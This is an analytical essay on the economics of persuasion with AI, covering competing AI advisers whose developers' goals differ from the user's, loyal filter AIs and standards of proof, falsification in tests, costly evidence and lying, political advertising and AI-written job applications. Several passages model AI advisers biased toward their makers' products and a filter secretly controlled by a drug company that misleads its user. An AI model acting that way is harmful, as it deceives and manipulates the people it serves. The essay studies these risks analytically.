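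None of the models has to share the user's goals. The assumption is that some weighted mix of the developers' goals comes close to hers. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's score, between 0 and 1, when she takes action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the score by developer *i*'s standard. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

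| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

The smaller ε is, the closer the mix comes to the user's goals. Nobody needs to know the weights, as long as they exist.

The doctor who consults several drug companies' AIs is a case where ε is zero. Each AI prefers better treatments but also gives a bonus to its own company's drug. Every drug has one maker, so when all the companies take part, the simple average of their goals gives each drug the same bonus. Equal bonuses don't change the ranking, so the average ranks treatments as the doctor would.

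The main result is that if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, then her average score in every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get with that adviser. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own model.

The proof is short. If one developer switched to the perfectly aligned adviser's way of talking, the user would take her best action, whichever developer it was. In equilibrium no developer wants to switch, so each likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the one with perfect advice. The equilibrium outcome therefore scores at least as high on any weighted mix of their goals. One such mix matches the user's own goals to within ε. The match can be off by ε for each of the two outcomes, so she can lose up to 2ε compared with perfect advice.

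This argument assumes that every model has the same information, so that any developer could provide the perfect advice. The assumption is false if a company keeps its trial results private.

In a second version, the user doesn't act strategically. She reports her honest estimates in each round and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. The guarantee still roughly holds if her information and the models' information overlap in a suitable way. But with two actions, the formula gives a worst case of over 100 trillion rounds to bring one of its error terms down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Real conversations might need far fewer, though the formula doesn't show that they would.

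In the version that looks most practical, the user tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2ε compared with an aligned adviser, this time without any extra assumption about the information. A developer whose model she doesn't choose still cares what she does, so it has a reason to offer slightly better advice to win her back.

The two lawyers, by contrast, fail this condition badly. Their goals don't depend on whether the defendant is guilty, so no mix of those goals can reproduce a judge's wish to be right. If she scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, ε is 0.5 and the guarantee is empty. Yet she still learns everything, as the belief test showed. The lawyers reveal the truth because each wants to win every borderline case, while the drug companies' AIs reveal it because each cares a little about the patient and their biases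 cancel out. A market could have either protection without the other.

### Evidence on competing advisers

Collina and colleagues first tested whether mixes of imperfect models come closer to a user's goals than single models do. They created 100 AI advisers by rewording one prompt 100 times, then had them rate ethical scenarios or films. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser on the ethical scenarios and over 70% less on the films. They also compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans, and again the best mix came closer than any one model.

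These results support the assumption only loosely. In the ethics test the "human" was itself a language model, and the advisers were rewordings of its own prompt, so it is not very surprising that a mix of them came close. Another test, with advisers based on different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results. But these tests all measured average error, while the theorem concerns the largest error over all actions and states. A mix could therefore match the user on most questions and still be badly wrong on the one that matters to her.

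The researchers also computed equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to six advisers. The user's score never fell below the theoretical minimum and was usually higher. Adding a second adviser improved it significantly in most cases. However, these games represented the players as tables of numbers, so the results don't show that real developers or their models would reach an equilibrium.

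When several senders try to persuade one receiver, the senders might not find an equilibrium, and the receiver might not find its best response. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) studies these games as computing problems, and Collina and colleagues cite its proofs that both are hard to compute in the worst case.

The outcome also depends on whether the advisers take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a trial in which the prior probability of guilt is 2/3 and each lawyer plans as if he were the judge's only source. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer uses a noisy signal that gets half of the guilty acquitted. The judge hears both lawyers and is still right only two-thirds of the time, no better than if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. Two AI persuaders trained separately on human users, without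 a rival, might behave this way.

### When all the persuaders lean the same way

If a second prosecutor replaces the defense lawyer, neither prosecutor gains by adding evidence when the judge's probability of guilt is 0 or at least 0.5. The original scheme, with its 60 convictions, is therefore an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the judge is no more accurate than with one prosecutor, despite having a second source of evidence.

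Independent evidence doesn't necessarily help the judge either. Suppose each prosecutor runs his own independent test, which reports "guilty" for all of the guilty and about 65.5% of the innocent. One "guilty" report raises the probability of guilt to only about 40%, so the judge would acquit. But both tests report "guilty" for all of the guilty and only about 43% of the innocent, since 0.655 × 0.655 is about 0.43. Two "guilty" reports therefore raise the probability to 50%, and she convicts the same 60 people as under the original scheme. Neither prosecutor can do better given what the other is doing.

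Full revelation is an equilibrium here too, because once one prosecutor reveals everything, the other can't change the outcome. But both prosecutors would prefer the 60 convictions. Li and Norman note that predictions of full revelation are less convincing when all the senders could do better under another outcome.

A shared bias also undermines the guarantee for AI advisers. If every drug company's AI adds 0.3 to the score of any drug treatment, relative to exercise or doing nothing, every weighted mix contains the same 0.3 bonus. The best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.15, so the doctor could end up 0.3 below what an aligned adviser would get her, however many companies join the market. If each AI instead favored only its own company's drug, the average bonus for a drug over no drug would be 0.1 with three companies, and would keep shrinking as more joined.

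Collina and colleagues argue that a mix might come close to the user's goals even without commercial balance. If developers all try to build aligned models and miss in random directions, the errors should average out. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough for a 95% chance of getting ε down to 0.1. Fewer might do, but they name only six companies as examples of providers, and the formula assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero. Models trained on similar data, or by companies that all profit from more use, could easily miss in the same direction. In the film test, the simple average of the 100 advisers did worse than the best single one, which is hard to explain if their errors were independent and centered on the truth.

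One dissenter can be enough to restore the truth, as in the example of the lone defense lawyer against fifty prosecutors, but only if someone has a reason to dissent. A drug maker will readily expose flaws in a competitor's trials. But no company makes much money when a patient takes no drug, so there may be nobody to argue for that option unless the patient's own AI does.

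## What a loyal filter can do

So far the patient has read the company's evidence herself. Suppose she now has a loyal, competent filter AI that sees every message before she does. The filter can block, compress or blur a message, and it can check whether the message's claims are true. It can also commit to a standard of proof by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be before it will support a switch to the new drug. The company writes with the filter in mind, so each power matters mostly for how it changes what the company sends.

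### Blocking and blurring

A patient loses nothing by blocking a skilled persuader. A company that can commission any study it likes can copy the prosecutor's scheme and get 60% of patients to switch, yet their decisions will be right 70% of the time, the same as with no report. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) considers a listener who must spend time or effort to listen. However little that takes, the prosecutor's scheme now leaves the listener worse off than deciding at once, so he doesn't listen and the sender persuades nobody. The sender has to provide information useful enough to justify the effort. If reading the company's report is as bad for the patient as losing five percentage points of accuracy, the report must make her right 75% of the time, and the company can then get at most 55% of patients to switch.

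The outcome can also be much worse. The paper proves that for any listening cost there is an equilibrium with no persuasion. The listener expects nothing useful and decides immediately. Because he is about to stop listening, the sender tries for a quick breakthrough that would only just change his mind, which isn't worth waiting for. A filter that blocks a company by default could have the same result. In the drug example, the patient would lose the honest trial report, which made her right 80% of the time.

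Blurring is subtler, and its effect depends on who moves first. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, study go-betweens who can hide or blur information but can't add any. The sender commits to a signal, the mediator sees which one, and only then does the mediator decide what to pass on. A single mediator never helps the sender, who can do no better than to choose a signal that the mediator would leave intact. With two possible states, the mediator leaves a pair of beliefs *q*₁ and *q*₂ intact if, for every weight α between 0 and 1,

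α*v*(*q*₁) + (1 − α)*v*(*q*₂) ≥ *v*(α*q*₁ + (1 − α)*q*₂)

where *v*(*q*) is the mediator's payoff when the receiver holds belief *q*. Now give the mediator the patient's own goals. Her chance of choosing correctly at belief *q* is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, and that function satisfies the condition for every pair of beliefs. So a loyal filter in this position passes everything on, and the company still wins its 60%. The exception is a patient who finds reading tiring. She would want some compression for its own sake, and the company would have to allow for that.

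A second mediator can change the behavior of the first. In one of the paper's examples, a mediator acting alone would blur a fully revealing report. It stops doing so when another mediator moves after it, because the second would blur the result further and wipe out the first one's gain. A patient's loyal filter can't deter an online platform in this way, because a loyal filter that moves last never blurs anything.

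If the blur is fixed before the company chooses its evidence, the company has to adapt to it. *Noisy Persuasion* (Tsakas and Tsakas, 2021) studies noisy channels of this kind, in which noise can make the sender more informative. Suppose the filter reduces every report to "better" or "no better" and passes on the wrong one 10% of the time. The company could previously give a false "better" in 43% of the cases where the drug was no improvement. It must now keep this to 36%, or the patient will stop acting on the report. At an error rate of 30%, the company has to be completely honest. Yet the patient is still right only 70% of the time, because the noise exactly cancels the benefit of the extra honesty. With any more noise, no report could persuade her.

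### Demanding stronger evidence

A standard of proof makes the company send better evidence without then spoiling it. Of every 100 patients, 30 would do better on the new drug. If the filter supports a switch only when the probability of benefit is at least *t*, then at least a share *t* of those who switch must come from the 30. The most the company can achieve is therefore

P(switch) = 0.3 / *t*

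It does this by persuading all 30 and as many of the others as the standard allows. A patient decides wrongly only if she is one of the others it persuades, so she is right with probability 1 − (0.3/*t* − 0.3), or 1.3 − 0.3/*t*. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the company's success rate from 60% to 33% and raises correct decisions from 70% to about 97%.

This assumes that the company can produce evidence of any strength. A high standard does much worse in the original drug example, where the company could only dress up reports from a single trial and even an honest favorable one justified a probability of just 63%:

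| Standard of proof | Switch, if any evidence is possible | Right choice, if any evidence is possible | Switch, with one trial | Right choice, with one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| 63% | 48% | 82% | 38% | 80% |
| 70% | 43% | 87% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% | 0% | 70% |

With one trial, the best standard is the highest that an honest report can meet. A stricter standard gives the company no reason to report honestly, or to report at all. So a demanding filter helps its human when the persuader has or can get better evidence and will be rewarded for sending it. When the persuader has no better evidence to offer, the same filter leads it to send nothing. Setting the standard requires a rough estimate of how good the available evidence could be, which is hard to make for a new drug and probably harder for a political claim.

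A second difficulty remains even when strong evidence exists. Suppose the filter has announced a standard of 90% and the company sends evidence that justifies 80%. The patient would want to act on it, since she would be right four times in five, so a filter that serves her wishes at that moment will let it through. But a company that expects this will send 80% evidence every time, and by the same logic 70% or 51%, until the standard is back where it started. The patient loses nothing by ignoring 50% evidence, so the company will believe a threat to ignore it, but it won't believe a threat to ignore 80% evidence unless something prevents the filter from letting that evidence through.

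This also makes it unclear what loyalty requires, because the patient is better off with the strict rule before any message arrives but would do better to drop it once the 80% evidence has arrived.

### Making the refusal stick

The simplest way to keep the patient from temptation is a filter that blocks every report that falls short of 90%. This kind of blurring achieved nothing for the loyal mediator who moved last, but it works here because the filter's rule is set before the company chooses its evidence. Software suits this role reasonably well. A filter with frozen code and a published rule is more predictable than a person's resolve, and the company could send test messages to confirm that it follows its rule. An override button would undo much of the filter's benefit if companies knew that patients often pressed it.

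People who can't commit to a decision can still attach a penalty to giving in. Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, take the example of a regulator deciding whether to keep an industry's tax break. She should keep it only if the firms would otherwise move abroad, which has a probability of 30%, and the industry's lobbyists can commission any study they like. Before meeting them, she publicly promises to abolish the tax break. Suppose a right decision adds 1 to her score and breaking the promise subtracts 0.8. She will now keep the tax break only if the probability that the firms would leave is at least 90%, so the lobbyists supply evidence that strong and she is right 97% of the time. But she also breaks her promise a third of the time, which lowers her score by an average of 0.27. Her average net score is 0.70, the same as without the promise.

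Tsakas and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. A fixed cost makes the sender more informative and leaves the receiver's net payoff unchanged, provided the cost isn't so large that nothing could persuade her. A filter that can't relent does better because no one incurs that cost, so the entire 97% is a gain.

An uncertain cost does help. The regulator might ask for legal advice that may or may not make it costly to keep the tax break, and arrange for it to arrive only after the lobbyists have designed their study. If the cost is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the lobbyists reveal everything and her net score is 0.85. In the best scheme, the cost is 0 half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, which raises her net score to 0.925.

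A filter could copy this by drawing its standard at random after the company has committed to its evidence. The best scheme corresponds to a standard that is 50% half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Evidence that justifies 80% confidence then gets through 80% of the time, and evidence that justifies 60% gets through 60% of the time, so the company gains nothing by diluting its evidence to reach more patients. However, the filter still has to turn away evidence that justifies 80% confidence one time in five, which the patient won't like. The regulator doesn't have this problem, because once the cost is real, she wants to refuse.

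### Checking claims that the company can fake

A filter can respond to a vague claim by assuming the lowest quality consistent with it. In Titova and Zhang's example, a company truthfully says that its drug's quality is "at least 20", which a check for lies won't catch. If the filter treats this as exactly 20, companies with good drugs have to be specific. This approach is safe here because the patient loses nothing if the filter rejects the vague claim.

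Checking is harder when the company can tamper with what the filter checks. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) starts from the example of car makers that fitted devices to lower emissions only during the official test. In its model, an agent who wants approval can secretly misreport the true state, and larger misreports reduce the agent's payoff more.

Suppose a drug's true benefit lies between −30 and 50, and the patient should switch if it is above 0. Each point of exaggeration costs the company a fortieth of what a switch is worth to it. If the filter sets the pass mark at 0, the company will exaggerate every bad drug's benefit enough to pass, since even the worst needs only 30 points. The filter should set the mark at 40 instead. A drug with a true benefit of 10 is then 30 points short, and the company will make up the difference because doing so costs less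 than the switch is worth. A drug below 0 would need more than 40 points, which costs more than the switch is worth. All the good drugs pass, many through exaggeration, and none of the bad ones do. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they show that the best test must induce it.

When faking gets cheaper, the filter has to approve some bad drugs to deter it. If each faked point costs a sixtieth of the prize, even a pass mark of 50 won't deter faking for a drug whose true benefit is −5, because faking the missing 55 points still costs less than the prize. The filter can deter it only by approving such drugs about one time in twelve when their results are reported honestly. If faking costs even less, the filter may also have to turn down some good drugs. If it costs nothing, a test that can't detect faking gives the patient no useful information.

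An AI persuader can easily reword a claim, but altering patient records is probably much harder, so a filter should check the records where it can. It also helps to detect how much a company is faking overall, because the filter can then give passing grades less weight the more faking it finds. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta design a test on this principle, with one failing grade and a range of passing ones. It gives the receiver at least half the value of full information. With the patient's numbers, that would make her right at least 85% of the time.

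A filter that ranks messages instead of passing or failing them has a similar problem. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision maker who scores people or firms on data they can manipulate, as a search engine does when it ranks websites. Some are better at gaming the data than others, so a high score may reflect quality or just skill at gaming. The more weight the score carries, the more they game the data and the less accurately the score reflects quality.

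In their illustration, a naive ranker gives the data a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed it. Once people start gaming, a ranker that keeps re-estimating the weight from fresh data might settle at 0.7. But the best weight is lower, perhaps 0.6, because a lower weight discourages gaming and leaves the data cleaner. The ranker then has to keep the weight at 0.6 even though a new estimate from the cleaner data would be 0.75. If skill at gaming is unrelated to quality, these figures imply that the average squared error at 0.6 is about 27% of what it would be if the ranker ignored the data, a modest improvement on 30% at 0.7.

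Frankel and Kartik add that deliberately underusing information helps only if the people being scored react to this particular decision maker. A single bank that underuses credit data loses out to its competitors and changes nobody's behavior. Similarly, a drug company running one campaign for a million patients won't improve its evidence because one patient's filter is strict. It might if half of the patients used the same strict filter. Each user would then be tempted to loosen her own settings while still benefiting from the better evidence that everyone else's strictness had produced.

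### Writing around a predictable filter

Many people will use a personal AI more for a second opinion than as a gatekeeper, and an adviser who can guess that opinion can plan around it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model a person who averages her own initial view, an adviser's recommendation and, if she consults it, her AI's. The adviser can often predict what the AI will recommend by asking the same system, but he can't tell whether she will consult it.

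Suppose the patient expects the new drug to lower her blood pressure by 4 points more than the old one. Her AI agrees, the company wants her to believe 10, and she gives equal weight to her own expectation and each claim she hears. If she never consults her AI, the company claims 16, and the average of 4 and 16 is 10. If she always consults it, the company claims 22, and the average of 4, 4 and 22 is again 10. Consulting her AI makes the company exaggerate more but doesn't change what she ends up believing. The company misses its target only when it is unsure whether she will consult her AI. If it thinks the chance is even, it does best to claim about 18, and she ends up believing 10.9 if she doesn't consult her AI and 8.6 if she does.

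The patient in this model is more gullible than those in earlier sections, since she never asks why the company's number is so high. The company can say anything it likes, but Liu and Sinchaisri show that if it is penalized for straying from a reference figure, its claim moves back toward that figure. A filter that penalizes exaggeration therefore helps even a patient like this somewhat. An AI that the adviser can only partly predict also disrupts his strategy.

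In an online forecasting game, 69 people put weight on all three sources and kept about a third of it on their own first guess. When getting the AI's advice took an extra step, some people never tried and others tried but failed. A filter that people have to remember to consult is therefore unreliable, but that also makes it harder to plan around. A filter that every message passes through is more reliable but easier to plan around, and it has to block or check messages instead of just adding its own opinion to the average.

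### Attention guardians and the people who depend on them

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that everyone should have an agent that works only for them. Lazar, a philosopher, uses "attention guardian" for an agent that chooses what its user sees online. A platform's ranking system typically learns from clicks and serves the platform, while a guardian could ask its user what she wants to see and why. Kapoor and colleagues expect that otherwise the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media will supply these agents. Such a "platform agent" would decide what reaches its user and how to present it, and could subtly change what she believes and wants. Today she can at least get her news from several competing platforms.

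The case for guardians is strong if the alternative is an agent that works for the other side. The calculations above suggest it can be strong even if the alternative is no agent, since a filter with a 90% standard could take the patient from 70% to 97%. But to get that benefit, she has to let the filter hide information she would have acted on, and she may not be able to tell a strict filter from a corrupt one. If the drug company pays a filter to block a rival's honest trial, she sees nothing, just as she would if the trial had failed to meet the standard.

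Suppose the drug company secretly controls the filter and the patient trusts it completely. The filter tells her that the new drug is better whatever the truth is, so she always switches, and she is right 30% of the time. Blindly trusting a filter is still better on average than having none, as long as the chance that it is secretly controlled is below 40%. That margin is fairly generous for a single decision but less reassuring across a society, because a company that changes whom its filter serves does so for all its users on the same day.

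Kapoor and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the problem of making an agent loyal to its user is far from solved, and that companies that build guardians will be tempted by the same profit motive that corrupts platforms. Past attempts to decentralize digital technology have often failed. They want guardians to run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, use openly available models that no platform controls, and carry credentials that certify a duty to the user. They also want users to be able to take their data to another provider. They think even partial progress away from platform agents is worthwhile.

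That is a good reply to anyone who prefers platform agents, but it doesn't fully deal with dependence. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a platform agent would be hard to leave because it would have spent years getting to know its user, and the same is true of an excellent guardian. Exporting the data would help only if a new agent could learn as much from it. A user could also run several filters and keep the best, as in Collina and colleagues' model, but she would need some way of scoring them. That is difficult because, for example, a patient who stays on the old drug never finds out how she would have done on the new one. It might be more practical for the filter to keep everything it blocks and let an independent auditor inspect the record after the user's decision, when the evidence can no longer affect her choice.

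The writer Gwern (2026) proposes "Guardian Angels", models trained continually to imitate one user's personality and values, which would screen all incoming messages for propaganda and fraud. The proposal treats such an agent as trustworthy because its goals match its user's. But close imitation could work against a standard of proof. An exact copy of the patient would share her wish to act on the 80% evidence, and might share her reluctance to hear anything that contradicts her beliefs. A useful filter has to be stricter than its user in ways she would endorse when calm, and training it to imitate her day-to-day choices may not produce that strictness. Gwern also thinks the need for high security probably makes the system a job for a startup, which would sell first to customers such as chief executives and researchers and reach everyone else later.

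## Costly evidence and unequal resources

A lone defense lawyer can counter fifty prosecutors only if tests are free. Clinical trials, expert reports and advertising campaigns cost money, and a drug company can usually pay for far more of them than the maker of an old generic. How much this advantage helps the company depends largely on whether the receiver knows about it.

### A contest in which effort buys evidence

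Economists often describe lobbying, litigation and advertising with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive several such formulas from Bayes' rule. In their main example, a plaintiff and a defendant each spend resources on evidence, and more spending produces stronger evidence. The court compares the strength of the two sides' evidence, *e*₁ and *e*₂, by taking a ratio. Leaving out a term for bias, the likelihood ratio in favor of side 1 is

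*L* = (*e*₁ / *e*₂)ˢ

where *s* measures how sensitive the court is to evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya chose this form because psychologists have found that people judge brightness, loudness and even the strength of opinions by ratios. With a prior of π and *s* set to 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(side 1 is right) = π*e*₁ / (π*e*₁ + (1 − π)*e*₂)

Suppose the prior is 50% and side 1 puts in four times as much effort as side 2. The court's belief in side 1 is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if evidence grows in proportion to effort, and 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, if it grows with the square root of effort.

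These are also side 1's chances of winning if the court picks a winner at random, with odds that match its belief. A real court probably rules for the plaintiff whenever its belief passes some threshold. Under that rule, the outcome is certain if both sides know the court's prior. If the prior and the threshold are both 50%, for example, the side with even slightly stronger evidence always wins. If the threshold is 50% but the two sides know so little about the court that every prior seems equally likely, the chances are again 0.8 and 2/3. A small advantage in resources therefore matters most when the persuaders know their audience well. With the same uncertainty about the prior, a threshold of 90%, roughly "beyond reasonable doubt", would cut the chances of a plaintiff with four times the evidence to 31%.

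The truth also matters, because a true claim is usually easier to support. Suppose that the side in the right gets twice as much evidence for the same effort, and that each side is equally likely to be right:

| Effort of side 1 against side 2 | Side 1 wins when right | Side 1 wins when wrong | Right side wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 to 1, square-root returns | 80% | 50% | 65% |
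| 4 to 1, proportional returns | 89% | 67% | 61% |

With proportional returns, the richer side's overall chance of winning rises from 50% to 78%, while the court's accuracy falls by only six points.

Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider evidence that is a matter of luck. Each side either finds something convincing or finds nothing, and spending raises its chance of success, *h*. In the simplest case, side 1 wins with probability

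½ + (α/2)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far one unanswered piece of evidence moves the court. Here money has a ceiling, because no budget can raise *h* above 1. If α is 0.5 and the poorer side finds evidence 40% of the time, the richer side can't win more than 65% of the time however much it spends.

In either version, both sides can spend far more without changing either side's chances, as when opposing lawyers cancel each other out. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests*, work out how much each side would choose to spend and find that the contestants use up only part of the prize's value.

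### Discounting a rich sender

In these models, the court sees neither the spending nor the process that produced the evidence, and doesn't try to infer either. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that a party that spends more can therefore mislead the court. They defend the assumption as a reasonable approximation because psychologists find that people react to the messages in front of them without considering who might have produced them and why.

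A more careful receiver would ask how much the sender spent. Suppose a trial favors a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A patient with a prior of 50% sees one favorable result from a company that ran one trial, and her probability rises to 60%. Now suppose the company ran ten trials and tells her only that at least one was favorable. That would happen 99.99% of the time if the claim was true and 99.4% of the time if it was false. Her posterior is

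0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9940) ≈ 0.5015

The nine extra trials have made the company's announcement almost worthless. A patient who doesn't know about them still moves to 60%.

If a patient knows a company's budget, the company does better to publish all its results. Suppose she acts on a claim only if its probability is at least 52%. If the company reports only that at least one result was favorable, it never persuades her. If it publishes all ten results, it persuades her 63% of the time when the claim is true and 17% of the time when it is false. In this case, the company's money leaves her better informed, because if she went with the majority of the ten results and tossed a coin when they split evenly, she would be right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single trial.

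### What money buys from a rational receiver

But the patient rarely knows the budget. Suppose half of all companies run one trial and half run ten. Each company shows her one result, and those that ran ten show a favorable one if they have one. She knows this but can't tell which kind of company she is dealing with, so a favorable result raises her estimate from 50% to about 53%.

If she acts once she is 52% confident in a claim, a company that ran ten trials persuades her more than 99% of the time, whether or not its claim is true. A company that ran one trial persuades her 60% of the time if its claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. She reasons correctly, and her beliefs are accurate on average across all companies, but richer companies still persuade her more often. If she acts only at 55% confidence, no company can persuade her, so a company that ran one honest trial doesn't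 get the credit it deserves. The sender in Dai and colleagues' model has a similar problem because he can't prove that he has no unpublished experiments.

Money also matters when true claims cost different amounts to prove, or when one side has more to gain from proving them. Suppose a company has shown that its new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points. The old drug is equally likely to lower it by 8 points or by 14, and a trial to find out which would cost $50 million. A good result would bring the old drug's makers only $10 million in extra sales, so they don't run the trial. A patient taking the old drug expects it to lower her blood pressure by 11 points on average, so she sensibly switches to the new one. There is a 50% chance that she has given up the better drug. Even a perfectly rational patient can't fix this by discounting the company's evidence, because that evidence is accurate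 and the trial she needs was never run.

She can also go wrong by treating silence as an admission, as unraveling requires. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the old drug's makers have a good rebuttal to the company's advertising, and an 80% chance that they would publish it if they had one. When they publish nothing, she lowers the probability that a rebuttal exists to about 17%. But if they can't afford to answer, they would be silent with or without a rebuttal, so she should have stayed at 50%. Under the contest function, a side that spends nothing produces no evidence, and its opponent wins by spending any amount.

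A filter AI could help with two of these problems by searching trial registers for the nine missing results and finding out whether the silent side had any money. It couldn't do much about the trial that nobody ran unless many patients' filters pooled money to pay for it.

### When lying has a price

So far the senders have chosen which true results to show. They could also lie, which can take effort, damage their reputation or expose them to legal risk. Navin Kartik and other economists have modeled a single sender who loses more by telling bigger lies. In one case, the sender exaggerates whatever the truth is, and the receiver still works it out. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) adds a second sender with opposed interests. The truth is a number that both senders know, and each sender reports a number. The receiver then chooses between two options.

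If lying is impossible, the decision-maker always chooses correctly. If lying is free, the senders never tell her enough to always choose correctly. At intermediate costs, Vaccari finds some equilibria in which she always chooses correctly, but he rejects them as implausible. In his main example, she would have to disbelieve two opposed senders who had both told her the same truth. He therefore looks for equilibria in which she treats higher reports as better news, and shows that the senders then randomize between truth and lies.

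In the drug example, let the truth be the new drug's advantage over the old one, equally likely to be anything from −20 to 20. One company always wants the patient to switch, and the other never does. Either would exaggerate by up to 10 points to win, at a cost proportional to the size of the lie. Since the companies are equally matched, the patient follows whichever report is further from zero.

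If the true advantage is 6, the new drug's maker can say so. To beat that, the rival would have to claim less than −6, a lie of more than 12 points that isn't worth its cost, so it tells the truth too. Both companies also tell the truth whenever the true advantage is above 5 or below −5. Closer to zero, each company sometimes lies, and Vaccari's formulas imply that the patient chooses wrongly 38% of the time when the true advantage is 2.5 and half the time when it is zero. Overall, she chooses correctly about 92% of the time. If lying costs half as much, so that each company would exaggerate by up to 20 points, this falls to about 83%. If lying costs nothing, it falls to 50%.

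Most of these errors do little harm, because they happen when the two drugs are nearly equal. But when lying is easier, she can go wrong in a wider range of cases, so larger mistakes become possible. Vaccari mentions deepfake videos as a technology that changes how easy it is to lie, but leaves the effects to future work.

Lying may also cost one side less than the other. A receiver who knows this can demand more from the side that lies more cheaply. Under Vaccari's conditions, a claim of 20 from a company that would exaggerate by up to 20 points only balances an opposing claim of 10 from a company that would exaggerate by up to 10. As with the ten trials, she can correct for the difference only if she knows about it, and she may find it hard to tell how cheaply a rival's AI can produce a convincing false report.

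### Political advertising and competing frames

Elections can test the effect of unequal spending when both sides advertise heavily and everyone knows they are biased. Campaigns spend more where they expect it to matter, so simply comparing spending with votes would be misleading. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing neighboring American counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Campaigns buy airtime for whole markets, and a set of border counties holds only about 5% of a market's population, so the difference in advertising between two neighbors is close to random.

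Fayette County and Shelby County in Illinois are both rural and have about 22,000 people each. Before the 2008 election, stations in Fayette's market aired thousands of presidential ads, while those in Shelby's aired fewer than twenty. Spenkuch and Toniatti made thousands of such comparisons across the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections, using audience measurements to estimate how many ads people saw.

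The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but a candidate's margin grew by about half a percentage point when the average adult saw about 22 more ads for that candidate than for the opponent. People in neighboring counties were choosing between the same candidates, so this is close to a direct measurement of the effect of shifting resources.

Half a point is small, but some elections are decided by less. In *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, an article on an earlier draft of the study, Pavlus notes that George W. Bush ran twice as many ads as Al Gore in Florida in 2000. Spenkuch told him that without this advantage, Bush would have lost about 2% of the vote relative to Gore, and therefore the presidency.

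That estimate also shows that an election is far from the simplest contest function, in which returns are proportional and a two-to-one advantage would turn an even race into a 67–33 win. The estimated two-point gain in the margin turns it into 51–49, which corresponds to a sensitivity *s* of only about 0.06. Voters already know a lot about presidential candidates, and a few dozen short ads add little. An AI persuader writing to people about an unfamiliar drug or a local ballot measure may face much weaker prior opinions.

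Economists disagree about how political ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters who lived near each other on opposite sides of media market borders, and found that advertising changed which party's supporters turned out. They think this could explain much of the effect on vote shares. Gregory Martin modeled Senate and governor races in 2002 and 2004, and concluded that advertising works more by persuading voters than by informing them. If the first explanation is right, advertising is partly a contest over who votes, and a filter that checked facts would be of little use in that contest.

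Money can also pay for repetition, though some evidence suggests that repetition matters less than the quality of the argument. In experiments that the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, people read competing framings of two disputes, one over limits on urban growth and the other over an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame affected opinions more than how often people saw it, and competition changed the influence of framing without removing it. If this carries over to AI persuaders, a rich principal may gain more from a better model than from sending more messages.

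### Cover letters after AI made them cheap

AI has already made one kind of persuasion, the tailored job application, almost effortless. Before ChatGPT, an application that responded closely to the advertisement showed that the applicant had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to the job, and estimated how much employers would pay for better tailoring.

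Before ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by about $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote a better-tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the advertisement and applying.

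In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that wrote applications. Applications written with it scored 11.9 on the tailoring scale in 2024, compared with an average of 5.2 before ChatGPT. Among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. By 2024, a better-tailored application was worth only about $15 to employers and no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63.

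Employers seem to have discounted the easily produced signal much as a rational receiver should, and they began doing so soon after ChatGPT's release. That protected them from being fooled but couldn't restore the lost information. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5% as workers competed on price. High-ability workers lost the most, because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't easily underbid the others.

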